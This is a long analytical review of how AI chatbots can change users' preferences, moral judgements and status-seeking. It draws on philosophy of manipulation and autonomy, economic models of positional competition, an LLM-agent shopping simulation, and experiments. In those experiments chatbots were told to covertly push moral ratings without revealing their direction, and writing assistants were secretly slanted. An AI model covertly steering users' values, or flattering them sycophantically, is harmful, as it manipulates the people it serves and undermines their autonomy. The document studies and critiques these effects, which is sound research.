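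On this view, whether the chatbot wronged the woman depends on facts about her that the protective rule leaves out. It helped her if she had long wished to be more driven, but it made her into someone she didn't want to be if she had watched a parent live for work and hoped never to do the same. Ashton and Franklin add that meta-preferences are usually more stable than preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

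The woman now approves of her ambition, but her approval may come from the same two years of conversations. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could change people's meta-preferences and so appear to have permission to change the rest. Kanwal and Tran's formal test of reflective endorsement has this weakness, because it measures how dissatisfied a person is with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end. A chatbot that made the woman ambitious and also made her happy about it would pass. They mention judging over a longer window instead, but that helps only if the window includes her views from before the change.

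Parfit discusses a similar problem, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. The problem is whether he should preserve his chance of a respectable middle age. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give his future values the same weight as his present ones, because he now thinks them worthless. In Parfit's view, a person has to judge by the values she now believes are better justified.

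The same reasoning applies to the older man looking back, and to the woman. She would probably approve of her new values even if they were a corruption, so her approval is weak evidence that they are an improvement. Parfit argues that someone who expects to grow wiser has reason to trust her later values, though if she can already predict them and thinks them better, she has in effect adopted them. If she expects to grow less wise, she should trust her earlier values. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse and worse selections of their own poems as they get older. He doesn't think either assumption is generally more likely to be right, so cases like the woman's remain normatively ambiguous.

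### Whether anyone can agree in advance

The chatbot could have asked her permission at the start, before it had any influence over her answer. But the philosopher L. A. Paul has questioned whether people can judge such changes beforehand. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change people in two ways at once. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* describes these as epistemic and personal transformations. Tasting durian for the first time is an epistemic transformation, because someone can learn what it is like and how much she values it only by tasting it. A personal transformation changes someone's core preferences and priorities.

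Paul (2019) illustrates the problem with an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Even if you learned everything a human can know about vampires, you wouldn't know what it is like to be one. In the formula from decision theory, you can't fill in the utility u of becoming a vampire, and accepting would change your u for everything else. Paul therefore asks how anyone could make this choice rationally.

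The argument only partly applies to the woman. Ambition is much less foreign to her than vampirism, since she knows ambitious people and has probably wanted things badly herself. She could also refuse for reasons that don't depend on how ambition feels, such as a promise to her partner.

However, her change was slow, and *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. There is then no obvious moment for the chatbot to ask permission, and each conversation looks too minor to need it. A slow change does give her more chances than Dracula's guest to notice what is happening and stop. But each time she checks, she judges the change by slightly more ambitious values than the time before.

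### Judging the process

People also have preferences about how they change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. They observe that people generally like to develop through knowledge and experience they sought out themselves. This suggests judging an influence by its method. If a mentor and a chatbot could each leave someone with the same ambition, one could wrong that person and the other not, because they used different methods.

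Most of this work tries to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they define it as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. No account fits every case. The trickery account covers lying and inducing misplaced guilt, but not open nagging. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would count graphic pictures of what smoking does as manipulation, though many people find them acceptable.

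Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that a definition for AI systems might use.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It matters because she can't consent to or resist an influence she doesn't know about. The woman knows that she is talking to a chatbot but not that its answers favour her career. Carroll and colleagues find it unclear whether a covert system must hide how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or the fact that it is operating at all. Even designers don't fully understand these systems, so almost every AI system would be covert under a strict standard.

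They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Nagging doesn't fit any of these categories. Suppose the chatbot reminded her every morning that her former classmates were being promoted. She would know exactly what it was doing and might hate it, but she could ignore it, so it would hardly be coercion. Ashton and Franklin reject the covertness requirement and hold that people can be manipulated in ways they fully understand.

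A system has **intent** if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would also cover accidents, such as a system that does something covert and harmful once while trying out actions at random. Some philosophers require less than a plan. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows the target any reasons. Klenk's account would apply to a company that trained a chatbot to retain subscribers and never checked how the chatbot did it.

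**Incentives** to change users appeared in Bob's case, and the woman's chatbot had one if raters preferred encouraging answers about careers. An incentive alone isn't manipulation, because the system may never act on it. A system could also manipulate someone by chance, without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Identifying incentives is therefore more useful for preventing manipulation than for defining it.

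**Harm** is the hardest of the four to apply without assuming an answer. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues consider, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. The woman has a higher salary and less time with her partner, and her earlier and later selves would disagree about whether that makes her better off. Manipulation can also be wrong without doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may have been right to do it, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

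The chatbot's influence may still be wrong even though it said nothing false. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can truthfully tell you about recent crashes.

Judging an influence by its process explains better than the other approaches why people object to hidden persuasion but accept good teaching. This approach is less helpful if the chatbot favours careers only because its training text does. In that case, nobody may have planned to change the user's values or rewarded the chatbot for changing them, and the remaining complaint is that she didn't know about the slant. That complaint seems valid but small compared with the change in her values.

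### Governing an influence that nobody can avoid

Kanwal and Tran start by pointing out that it is difficult to be neutral. A chatbot that answers a question about a job offer has to mention something first, and the order may matter. They add that societies shape preferences on purpose, for example when schools teach fairness or health agencies discourage smoking. They also draw on feminist and critical race scholarship to argue that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work and about speaking up for themselves. If the woman had avoided promotion because everyone around her disliked ambition in women, a chatbot that left her preferences alone would help preserve the effects of that pressure.

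Kanwal and Tran call their approach Constructive Alignment. It asks a system to serve the user's wellbeing within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't set her wants, goals, commitments and values against one another, as when someone works to support a family and the work then damages family life.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back, she shouldn't wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
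- Bounded influence: the system may move her preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The woman's chatbot would satisfy reflective endorsement, and perhaps epistemic integrity too. It might fail on inner coherence if she still wants a close relationship. Bounded influence is the constraint most directly aimed at her case. If Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences at time t with the chatbot and under the baseline, the constraint requires

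Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t,

where B is a total budget and δ is a cap. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she can be from the baseline at any one time.

A fixed budget also penalises lasting changes, including ones she welcomes, such as greater confidence. Suppose the chatbot moves her 0.01 units further from the baseline each week for 50 weeks, and she then stays 0.5 units away. The running total of her weekly distances from the baseline is 12.75 after 50 weeks and 37.75 after 100, although she did not change in the second 50.

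A company can't justify steering users towards ambition by saying that any answer would have had some effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the weakness of this kind of argument with a man on a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He takes advantage of this to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The push is inexcusable even though some bumping was inevitable.

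Some influence may also be avoidable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. He argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) replies that many choices can be worded in a large number of equivalent ways that give roughly the same results. The casino bets show that this isn't true of every choice, but a chatbot could at least avoid the wordings known to affect what people choose.

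Kanwal and Tran consider influence inevitable, but their five constraints are meant to rule out some uses of it. They accept that these aren't the only correct constraints and that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. In practice, their approach depends on the other approaches. Bounded influence partly protects existing preferences, reflective endorsement relies on the user's own approval, and epistemic integrity restricts the means of influence. The advantage of their approach is that designers have to set these limits openly.

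### Epistemic autonomy and Koralus's dilemma

A person can lose epistemic autonomy even if her preferences stay the same. Koralus defines autonomy as ownership of one's judgements about what is true and what to do, and distinguishes it from agency, the ability to act effectively. If a chatbot predicted a person's tastes perfectly and made every decision for her, she would get what she wanted but form very few judgements of her own.

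Koralus argues that AI forces people to choose between two risks. As life offers more options and raises more questions, people who decide everything without help will become overwhelmed and ineffective, especially if they compete with others who use AI. But if people rely on AI to narrow their options and frame their choices, their priorities may come less and less from themselves. Whoever controls the system then steers them, and he fears that their lives would be run by something like autocomplete.

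Personalisation makes the steering harder to contest. Everyone who buys a sugary drink sees the same warning label and can argue about it, but if a chatbot frames each user's choices differently, users have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus thinks a general notice that the system may contain nudges would be of little use, like a cookie banner.

Koralus's solution depends on the claim that people aim for judgements that would survive an appropriate range of further questions. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning, and argues that outside help preserves autonomy if it brings people closer to it. For example, suppose you believe that it is noon because your watch shows that time, and someone asks whether you would really know the time if the watch had stopped and happened to be right. You may change your mind about what knowledge is, and the new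 view is your own no matter who asked.

Asking questions isn't enough to support a person's autonomy. In one of Koralus's examples, a man in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which is what he would choose on careful reflection. The delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today. He worries about missing out and orders that instead, for a reason he would reject on reflection. By this standard, a chatbot that asked the woman what she would do with more seniority might support her autonomy, while one that kept mentioning her classmates' promotions probably wouldn't. Koralus wants developers to build assistants that question people as a good philosophy tutor would.

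Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. A possible reply is that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, which is also a loss of autonomy.

### Deferring to a better adviser

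Koralus's dilemma looks less severe if people can exercise autonomy by relying on an adviser. People defer to doctors and accountants without feeling that they have given up control of their lives. A person who knows the limits of her knowledge, picks an adviser for good reasons and remains free to leave is using her own judgement to decide whom to trust. Working everything out alone would often give her worse answers and leave her less time for the questions she cares about.

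Koralus's own theory supports some of this. He accepts that nobody can examine every question, so people need surroundings in which their quick decisions are usually ones they would stand by. If he stocks his fridge carefully, he can eat from it without thinking about nutrition each time. A carefully chosen adviser could work the same way.

The reply is more convincing for beliefs than for preferences. An accountant knows better than her client what a pension plan will pay, and that belief concerns p in the decision formula. It is less clear that anyone could know better than the woman how much seniority should matter to her. She might reasonably take advice on that too, perhaps from an older colleague whose career she has watched and whose regrets she can ask about. A chatbot has no career for her to examine. Schiller and colleagues observe that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no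 position of its own in the world and exists only in relation to its user's position.

Deferring to AI can also weaken the judgement people need to tell when deferring is reasonable. Koralus points out that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, so widespread reliance on AI could shape the standards by which they judge their choices, including the choice to keep using AI. A client can check her accountant's advice against her tax bill, but after two years the woman would be checking her chatbot's advice against an ambition it had helped to create.

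## Models of status competition and what AI could change in it

If the woman takes the senior job because she has come to care more about status, somebody else can't have it. The models of Bob and the polarised users leave out this effect on other people. Economists have studied this kind of competition in detail since the 1970s.

According to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch used the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all unless quality falls. Examples are leadership jobs, suburban land and paintings by Old Masters. Some of these goods have physical limits, and others have social limits. A status symbol, for example, gives less satisfaction as more people own it, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once tourists arrive.

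When more people want such a good, Hirsch expected them to crowd it, outbid each other for it, or face what he called a longer obstacle course. For example, candidates for leadership jobs spend more years in education to reach posts that once required fewer. Tyssedal points out that such competition, often called zero-sum, is only roughly so. Supply can sometimes grow a little, and competitors can lose more in total than they gain because the extra effort is often wasted. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, compares the problem to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does.

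### A game in which both players lose

The economist Robert Frank emphasizes comparison rather than supply. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) argues that people care about relative consumption more in some areas of life than in others, and that this leads to arms races in spending on the goods they compare most. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, he gives the example of job seekers who match each other's spending for fear of missing out on the job, even though nobody's chances improve when they all spend more.

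A small game shows why they do it anyway. Suppose the woman and a colleague both want to be admired at work, and there are 10 points of admiration to share between them. Either can buy an expensive watch, which subtracts 3 points from the buyer's result. If only one has a watch, that person gets all 10 points. Otherwise they get 5 each. The table gives her result first and her colleague's second.

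| | Colleague buys no watch | Colleague buys a watch |
|---|---|---|
| She buys no watch | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| She buys a watch | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If her colleague has no watch, buying one raises her result from 5 to 7. If he has one, buying raises it from 0 to 2. Each therefore does better by buying, whatever the other does, but when both buy they get 2 each instead of 5. In general, if the admiration is worth S and the watch costs c, both will buy whenever c is less than S/2, and each ends up worse off by c than if neither had.

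Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, extend this to a whole society in which people care about their rank in spending on one visible good. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own spending, everyone spends more on this good than is efficient. If the society gets richer, almost everyone spends more on display, and people at any given income are worse off than people with that income were before. Greater equality makes the poor worse off, because when incomes are close together, a small increase in spending overtakes more people, so there is more reason to spend.

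These results depend on people caring about rank. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) instead assumes that people care about how far ahead or behind they are, which reverses some of the conclusions. If people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, greater inequality can make people at every income level worse off and make most of them spend more on display.

Frank's critics doubt that the damage is as widespread as he believes. Kashdan and Klein call several of his assumptions shaky, including that people fail to find voluntary solutions and that leisure is much less positional than the things he would tax. The two colleagues could agree not to buy watches, but thousands of strangers on a social media platform would find it much harder to reach such an agreement.

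### Whether people compare themselves this way

Freer and colleagues tested the premise of these models in their decal experiment, which put 224 people at the University of Essex into fixed groups of four. Participants earned tokens worth 50 pence by moving sliders on a screen, and any decals they bought vanished at the end of each round. Almost two thirds of participants bought nothing in an average round of the first ten, which means that many didn't compete.

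In the last five rounds, participants could revise their purchases after seeing what the others had bought. Among people who spent some but not all of their tokens, spending rose by roughly one token for each extra token their peers spent on average. This supports the idea that people respond to what others buy. But the experiment did not randomly assign peers' spending, and most people did not revise their purchases when they could, so the link may partly reflect groups drifting into shared habits.

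The evidence fits competition for rank less well. Someone who wanted only to overtake a peer would buy one more decal than that peer, but only about a third of the purchases researchers could check followed this pattern, and revising didn't make it more common. Freer and colleagues prefer a model in which people mind falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead, and respond less to peers who are far away from them. Their main evidence that people respond less to distant peers is weak, because it uses a measure of spending by higher-spending peers that automatically falls as a person spends more.

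In half the sessions, participants saw which username had bought what, and in the rest they saw the amounts without usernames. People in the identifiable groups spent only about one token more per round in the first ten rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Three things an AI system could change

The watch game depends on whom people compare themselves with, what it costs to display success, and which marks of success other people admire. An AI system could change all three. The models above are not about AI, so applying them to it is an inference except where a source makes the connection.

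The woman buys a watch because she compares herself with a colleague who might buy one. If she ignored him, she would only lose 3 points by buying the watch. A feed could instead add rivals she would never have met. In Hopkins's model, when people are rivalrous, higher incomes at the top can make the middle classes spend more on display and leave them worse off, even though their own incomes haven't changed. A feed that showed ordinary users more of the lives of the very rich might have a similar effect without anyone getting richer.

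*Mobile but Miserable* (Allmis, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people's well-being depends on whom they compare themselves with. In the third of US counties with the least social mobility, more mobility goes with higher well-being (a correlation of 0.27). In the most mobile third, it goes with slightly lower well-being (−0.08). The proposed explanation is that, in very mobile places, people who grew up together end up with very different incomes and keep comparing themselves with each other. In the paper's model, well-being keeps rising up to a higher level of mobility if people make friends with others of similar ability instead of similar background. County data can't prove that comparison is the cause. Recommenders that suggest friends or accounts to follow also affect whom people compare themselves with.

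A tool that makes display cheaper can start a status race, then make it less wasteful as the price keeps falling. If the watch costs 6 points, neither colleague buys it and each gets 5. At a price of 3, both buy it and each gets 2. At a price of 1, both still buy it, but each gets 4. If only one colleague has the tool, and pays 1 while the other would have to pay 6, that colleague gets 9 and the other gets 0.

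This assumes that nobody can own more than one watch, but someone who uses AI to polish her writing or photographs can always do a little more. Suppose each colleague can buy any amount of display, and whoever buys more gets all 10 points of admiration. In equilibrium each spends 5 points on average, so together they spend as much as the admiration is worth. Halving the price of display then doubles the amount they buy without reducing what they spend.

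Observers may also stop admiring something that anyone can produce, which matters for AI-written job applications. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that if people could no longer tell natural from artificial, they might give far more weight to personal connections and reputation, and the best signals would be the hardest to obtain. People would then compete for those signals instead.

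AI could also change which marks of status count without making any of them easier to get. A platform that displays follower numbers gives people a new way to rank each other, and so does an AI assessor that publishes scores. Jobs confer status too, and *What is Work For?* (2026) argues that a worker whose work AI changes might keep her job and income but still feel that her standing has fallen.

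### A simulated society of shoppers

*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study how an object becomes a mark of status. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, created 50 simulated residents of Los Angeles. Each was an agent run by the language model Gemma 3, with a written life story, a sum of money and a growing record of memories. Before an agent acted, the software prompted the model to answer three questions: what kind of situation this was, what kind of person the agent was, and what such a person would do.

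The agents shopped in a simulated market for food, clothing, gadgets and accessories, with five rounds of trading a day for five days. In the social condition, each agent also went on a first date with a new partner each day. A line of text described one thing the partner was wearing, such as a Rolex, and the two talked for 80 turns. The software added the date to their memories, which influenced what they bought the next day. In the control condition, the agents only shopped.

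With dates, luxury clothes, accessories and collectibles made up about 35% of purchases, compared with 21% without them. Their share of bids rose from 12% to 31%. Adding ordinary daily events without dates made little difference. In the social condition, agents bought more of the collectible Labubu doll as its price rose.

That pattern could mean that agents wanted the doll because its price was rising, or that their demand raised the price. Cross and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with prices fixed at their starting levels. Luxury goods now made up 48% of purchases, so rising prices were not what attracted the agents. But luxury goods still cost more than ordinary ones, which may have been part of their appeal.

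The effect also appeared with invented brands, which made up 29% of purchases with dates and 18% without. So agents didn't need to know a famous name, although the invented goods had prices and descriptions like those of real luxuries. Agents who dated saw what others wore, talked about fashion on 86% of dates, and had a reason to dress well simply because they were dating. The experiment can't show which of these turned ordinary demand into status-seeking.

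Cross and colleagues then extended some runs and added "influencer" agents, which were told to dismiss mainstream luxuries as inauthentic and praise newly introduced goods. When the influencers favoured hipster style, a vintage film camera attracted 54 bids on the tenth day of one run, far more than any other item. When they favoured streetwear, the hipster goods stayed flat and a limited-edition trainer sold for as much as $3,400. In both cases, the price of the earlier favourite, a Chanel handbag, stayed at about $2,000 or more. The influencers created new marks of status without eliminating the old one. An assistant that praised certain goods or careers to millions of users might do the same, but the study didn't test that.

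The simulation shows that imitation and memory can be enough to produce fashions among agents of this kind, but not how strongly people would react. Gemma was trained on human writing, which is full of people who admire handbags and dress up for dates, so the agents may have been reproducing familiar stories. They also had no real money to lose. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that language models give less varied answers than people do, and that the agents' simple memories probably explain why fashions formed in days instead of months or years. The researchers measured the agents' bids and purchases, and they interpret this behaviour as preferences.

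### Posting for likes

Social media platforms count approval in public, and a feed's ranking affects who gets it. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, Kanik and Hakobyan (2024, revised 2026) model people who post opinions partly to collect likes. Everyone's real opinion is fixed, so the model covers gaps between what people think and what they post, but not changes in preferences. People give a post a like only if it matches their own opinion. They enjoy getting likes and seeing popular posts they agree with, and dislike seeing popular posts they disagree with.

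Suppose 45 people are on one side of a topic, 45 are on the other and 10 are neutral, and each post reaches a quarter of each group. A neutral post gets 2.5 likes on average and a partisan post 11.25. In one of the paper's illustrations, each like on a person's own post is worth 2 points, plus 1 if the post is honest, or minus the distance between the post and the person's real opinion if it is dishonest. On an intense topic, where a neutral person is 1 unit from either side, an honest post earns her 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 points and a partisan post earns 11.25 × 1 = 11.25. All ten neutral people therefore post partisan views. The paper's formula gives these changes in each person's total, compared with honest posting by everyone.

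| | Light topic (distance 0.1) | Intense topic (distance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each neutral person | +4.8 | −30.6 |
| Each partisan | +11.9 | −7.8 |

On the intense topic, a neutral person gains 3.75 points from her own post but loses about 34 because her feed no longer contains neutral posts and has more popular posts that she disagrees with. Kanik and Hakobyan call this a popularity trap. If she alone returned to honest posts, she would lose the 3.75 points and everyone else's posts would stay the same. On light topics, such as tastes in food, the same behaviour can benefit everyone. When most people are neutral, the incentive reverses, and people with strong opinions may post neutral views.

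As in the watch game, each person does what is best for her and the group ends up worse off. But nobody in this model compares her likes with anyone else's, so it describes a desire for approval and would need an extra term to describe competition for status.

Kanik and Hakobyan also consider an algorithm that shows each post only to people who agree with it, up to a maximum audience. If the maximum is 20, a neutral person gets 10 likes and 30 points for an honest post, but 20 likes and 20 points for a partisan one, so she posts honestly. If the maximum is 60, the partisan post gets 45 likes and 45 points, so she goes back to pretending. Targeting therefore makes the trap less common only if it also limits how far posts can spread.

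This result contradicts the common view that feeds full of agreement increase polarisation, but it concerns only what people post. Opinions in the model never change, so the model can't include the kind of influence that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulated users. Testing whether likes change what real users post would require experiments and platform data.

### Whether AI could make status less scarce

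The watch game fixes the total amount of admiration at 10 points. One objection is that people can create more admiration by competing at different things. If the woman wants to be the best manager in the office and her colleague wants to be its best chess player, both can succeed. *Status Pivoting* (2020) reports that consumers who feel outranked often turn to another area where they think they do better and display their success there. *What is Work For?* similarly describes the labour market as having several competing hierarchies of prestige. AI tutors and recommenders might help more people find something they are good at and others who value it.

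However, new niches can't increase the supply of everything people compete for. The colleague's success at chess doesn't create a second senior job. Niches also help less if success in one area brings status in all the others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* discusses the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that when one kind of good becomes dominant, goods from other areas of life may lose value. If wealth or access to the best AI brought success in every niche, the same people could have the highest status in most of them.

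A more radical proposal is to let machines supply the admiration. *Everyone can be high status in utopia*, a half-joking essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people judge themselves against their own social circle rather than the whole world, and that they readily treat animals and chatbots as persons. Future designers could therefore build artificial companions whose esteem would feel real, and no human would have to be at the bottom. One commenter suspects that a need for esteem already draws people to sycophantic AI, while another doubts that this kind of solution reflects anything universal in human nature.

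The obvious objection to the proposal is that a machine's admiration doesn't raise a person's standing among other people. It wouldn't win the woman allies or give her colleagues any more reason to promote her. The proposal works better if what people want is to feel admired, and flattering chatbots may well make some users rank themselves higher.

The decal experiment suggests that people want some of both. Participants bought decals even when nobody could tell who had bought them, so part of their motive didn't depend on an audience, and an artificial admirer might satisfy some of that part. But those buyers were still comparing themselves with three real people, and praise from a machine wouldn't have changed how many decals those people had.

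## Experiments on chatbots and people's moral and value judgements

The models of changeable users and status races assume that something can change what people want. Experiments with volunteers can test whether talking with a chatbot does. Most have measured moral judgements or opinions about public policy. One measured values, including the two that concern status, but none of the experiments below measured people's status or their efforts to raise it.

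The most important difference between these experiments is what the researchers told the chatbot to do. Some told it to push people in a chosen direction, which shows what a company or government could achieve if it tried. Others told it to help people think without recommending anything, which is closer to the advice that the woman with the job offer wanted.

### Chatbots told to change moral judgements

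In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults, most of them students, to judge eight scenes of moderate wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After each scene, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

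For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. It was instructed to bring up aggravating considerations, such as foreseeable harm, if the first rating was below 5, and mitigating ones, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under, if it was above 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. As a control, a second chatbot built on the same language model discussed something harmless for the other four scenes, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

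| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control conversations (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People's ratings moved in the intended direction, whether the chatbot was meant to raise or lower them. The ratings it was meant to raise went up by 1.25 points and were 1.48 points above their starting level two weeks later. The ratings it was meant to lower went down by 0.50 points and were 0.67 points below their starting level after two weeks. The figures for the ratings it was meant to raise cover only 26 people because the other 21 had rated none of the acts they discussed below 5.

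Teng and colleagues also express these changes as Cohen's d, which divides a change by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Just after the conversation, d was 1.58 for the raised ratings and 0.83 for the lowered ones. For the raised ratings at two weeks, they give 2.269 in the text and 2.069 in the abstract, so one is presumably a misprint. Both look high, because a change of 1.48 points is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the first ratings, and a little less than one standard deviation if the wider spread of the last ratings is included. The changes in points are a safer guide. In the abstract, they say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

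Punishment ratings changed less consistently than judgements of wrongness. People whom the chatbot had pushed towards leniency did not want significantly less punishment at any stage, so persuading someone that an act is less wrong doesn't necessarily change how severely they think the person should be punished. Those it had pushed towards strictness wanted about one point more punishment, but the difference became significant only at the follow-up.

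The biggest problem with the design is regression to the mean. Suppose a participant's settled view of the manager is about 4.5, but she is in a hurry and gives him a 3. Her next rating will probably be closer to 4.5 whatever anyone says to her. Because the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, chance alone would have moved ratings in the same direction. The control row in the table doesn't show this effect because it averages high and low ratings together.

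Teng and colleagues therefore divided the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes of conversation, but the ratings that the chatbot had targeted did, which is good evidence for an immediate effect. Over the following two weeks, though, the high control ratings fell significantly and the low ones tended to rise, as regression to the mean predicts. The researchers point out that the targeted ratings held steady during that time. But they don't report whether targeted ratings had moved further from their starting level after two weeks than control ratings that started equally high or low, so some of the lasting change could be drift that would have happened anyway.

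Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who rates an act, discusses it for five minutes and then rates it again can easily suspect that the conversation was supposed to matter. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of any influence because they rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can find one chatbot convincing about cats and another convincing about nepotism and still notice that the second was arguing with her.

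A comparison with conversations about pets also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about an act for five more minutes, which might by itself lead people away from extreme ratings.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression to the mean by choosing at random which way a chatbot would push people. They gave 124 people a set of 20 moral dilemmas three times. The first time, people answered alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots before answering. One chatbot argued from moral rules that nobody may break, and the other argued for whatever does the most good overall. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate how strongly each person leaned towards rules and, separately, towards consequences.

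Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. After two weeks, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Chance can't easily explain these differences, since the groups started almost identical. These results are the stronger evidence that a persuasive chatbot's effect on moral judgement can last for two weeks, though some of it wore off.

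Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments instead of just going along with them. That may be too strong, because the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants could have repeated answers they remembered without changing how they would approach a new problem. However, in a second experiment the researchers found that the shifts carried over to people's views of contested social policies, which suggests that more than memory was involved.

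Both experiments also leave open whether a person making the same case would have been as persuasive. The same is true of *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which tested younger and older adults on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can save several people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, and in the other by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. After reading an AI-written argument against their own answer, 32% of participants reversed it in the first version and 37% in the second. The paper compares this with earlier findings that people give other people's advice only 20% to 30% of the weight in their judgements. But the earlier figure measures how far people move on average, while the new ones measure how many people switch sides, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether AI is more persuasive.

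### Writing assistants with a slant

A system can also influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest used an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favour one side.

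People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in their posts that it is good for society, and the assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only about one in nine whole from the assistant, so laziness alone does not explain the effect.

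In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% said that its suggestions weren't balanced. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes demand effects less of a worry here than in the Hong Kong experiment.

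One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written, much as people in the jam tasting seemed to infer their reasons. Another is that the people who used the assistant learned something new from its arguments, which the unaided writers did not see.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers addressed this in two later experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list shifted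 views less. The arguments alone therefore can't explain the whole effect, although people may also pay more attention to a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence than to a list.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. Williams-Ceci concludes that merely seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions. This is plausible, but these users chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the other participants before the experiment began.

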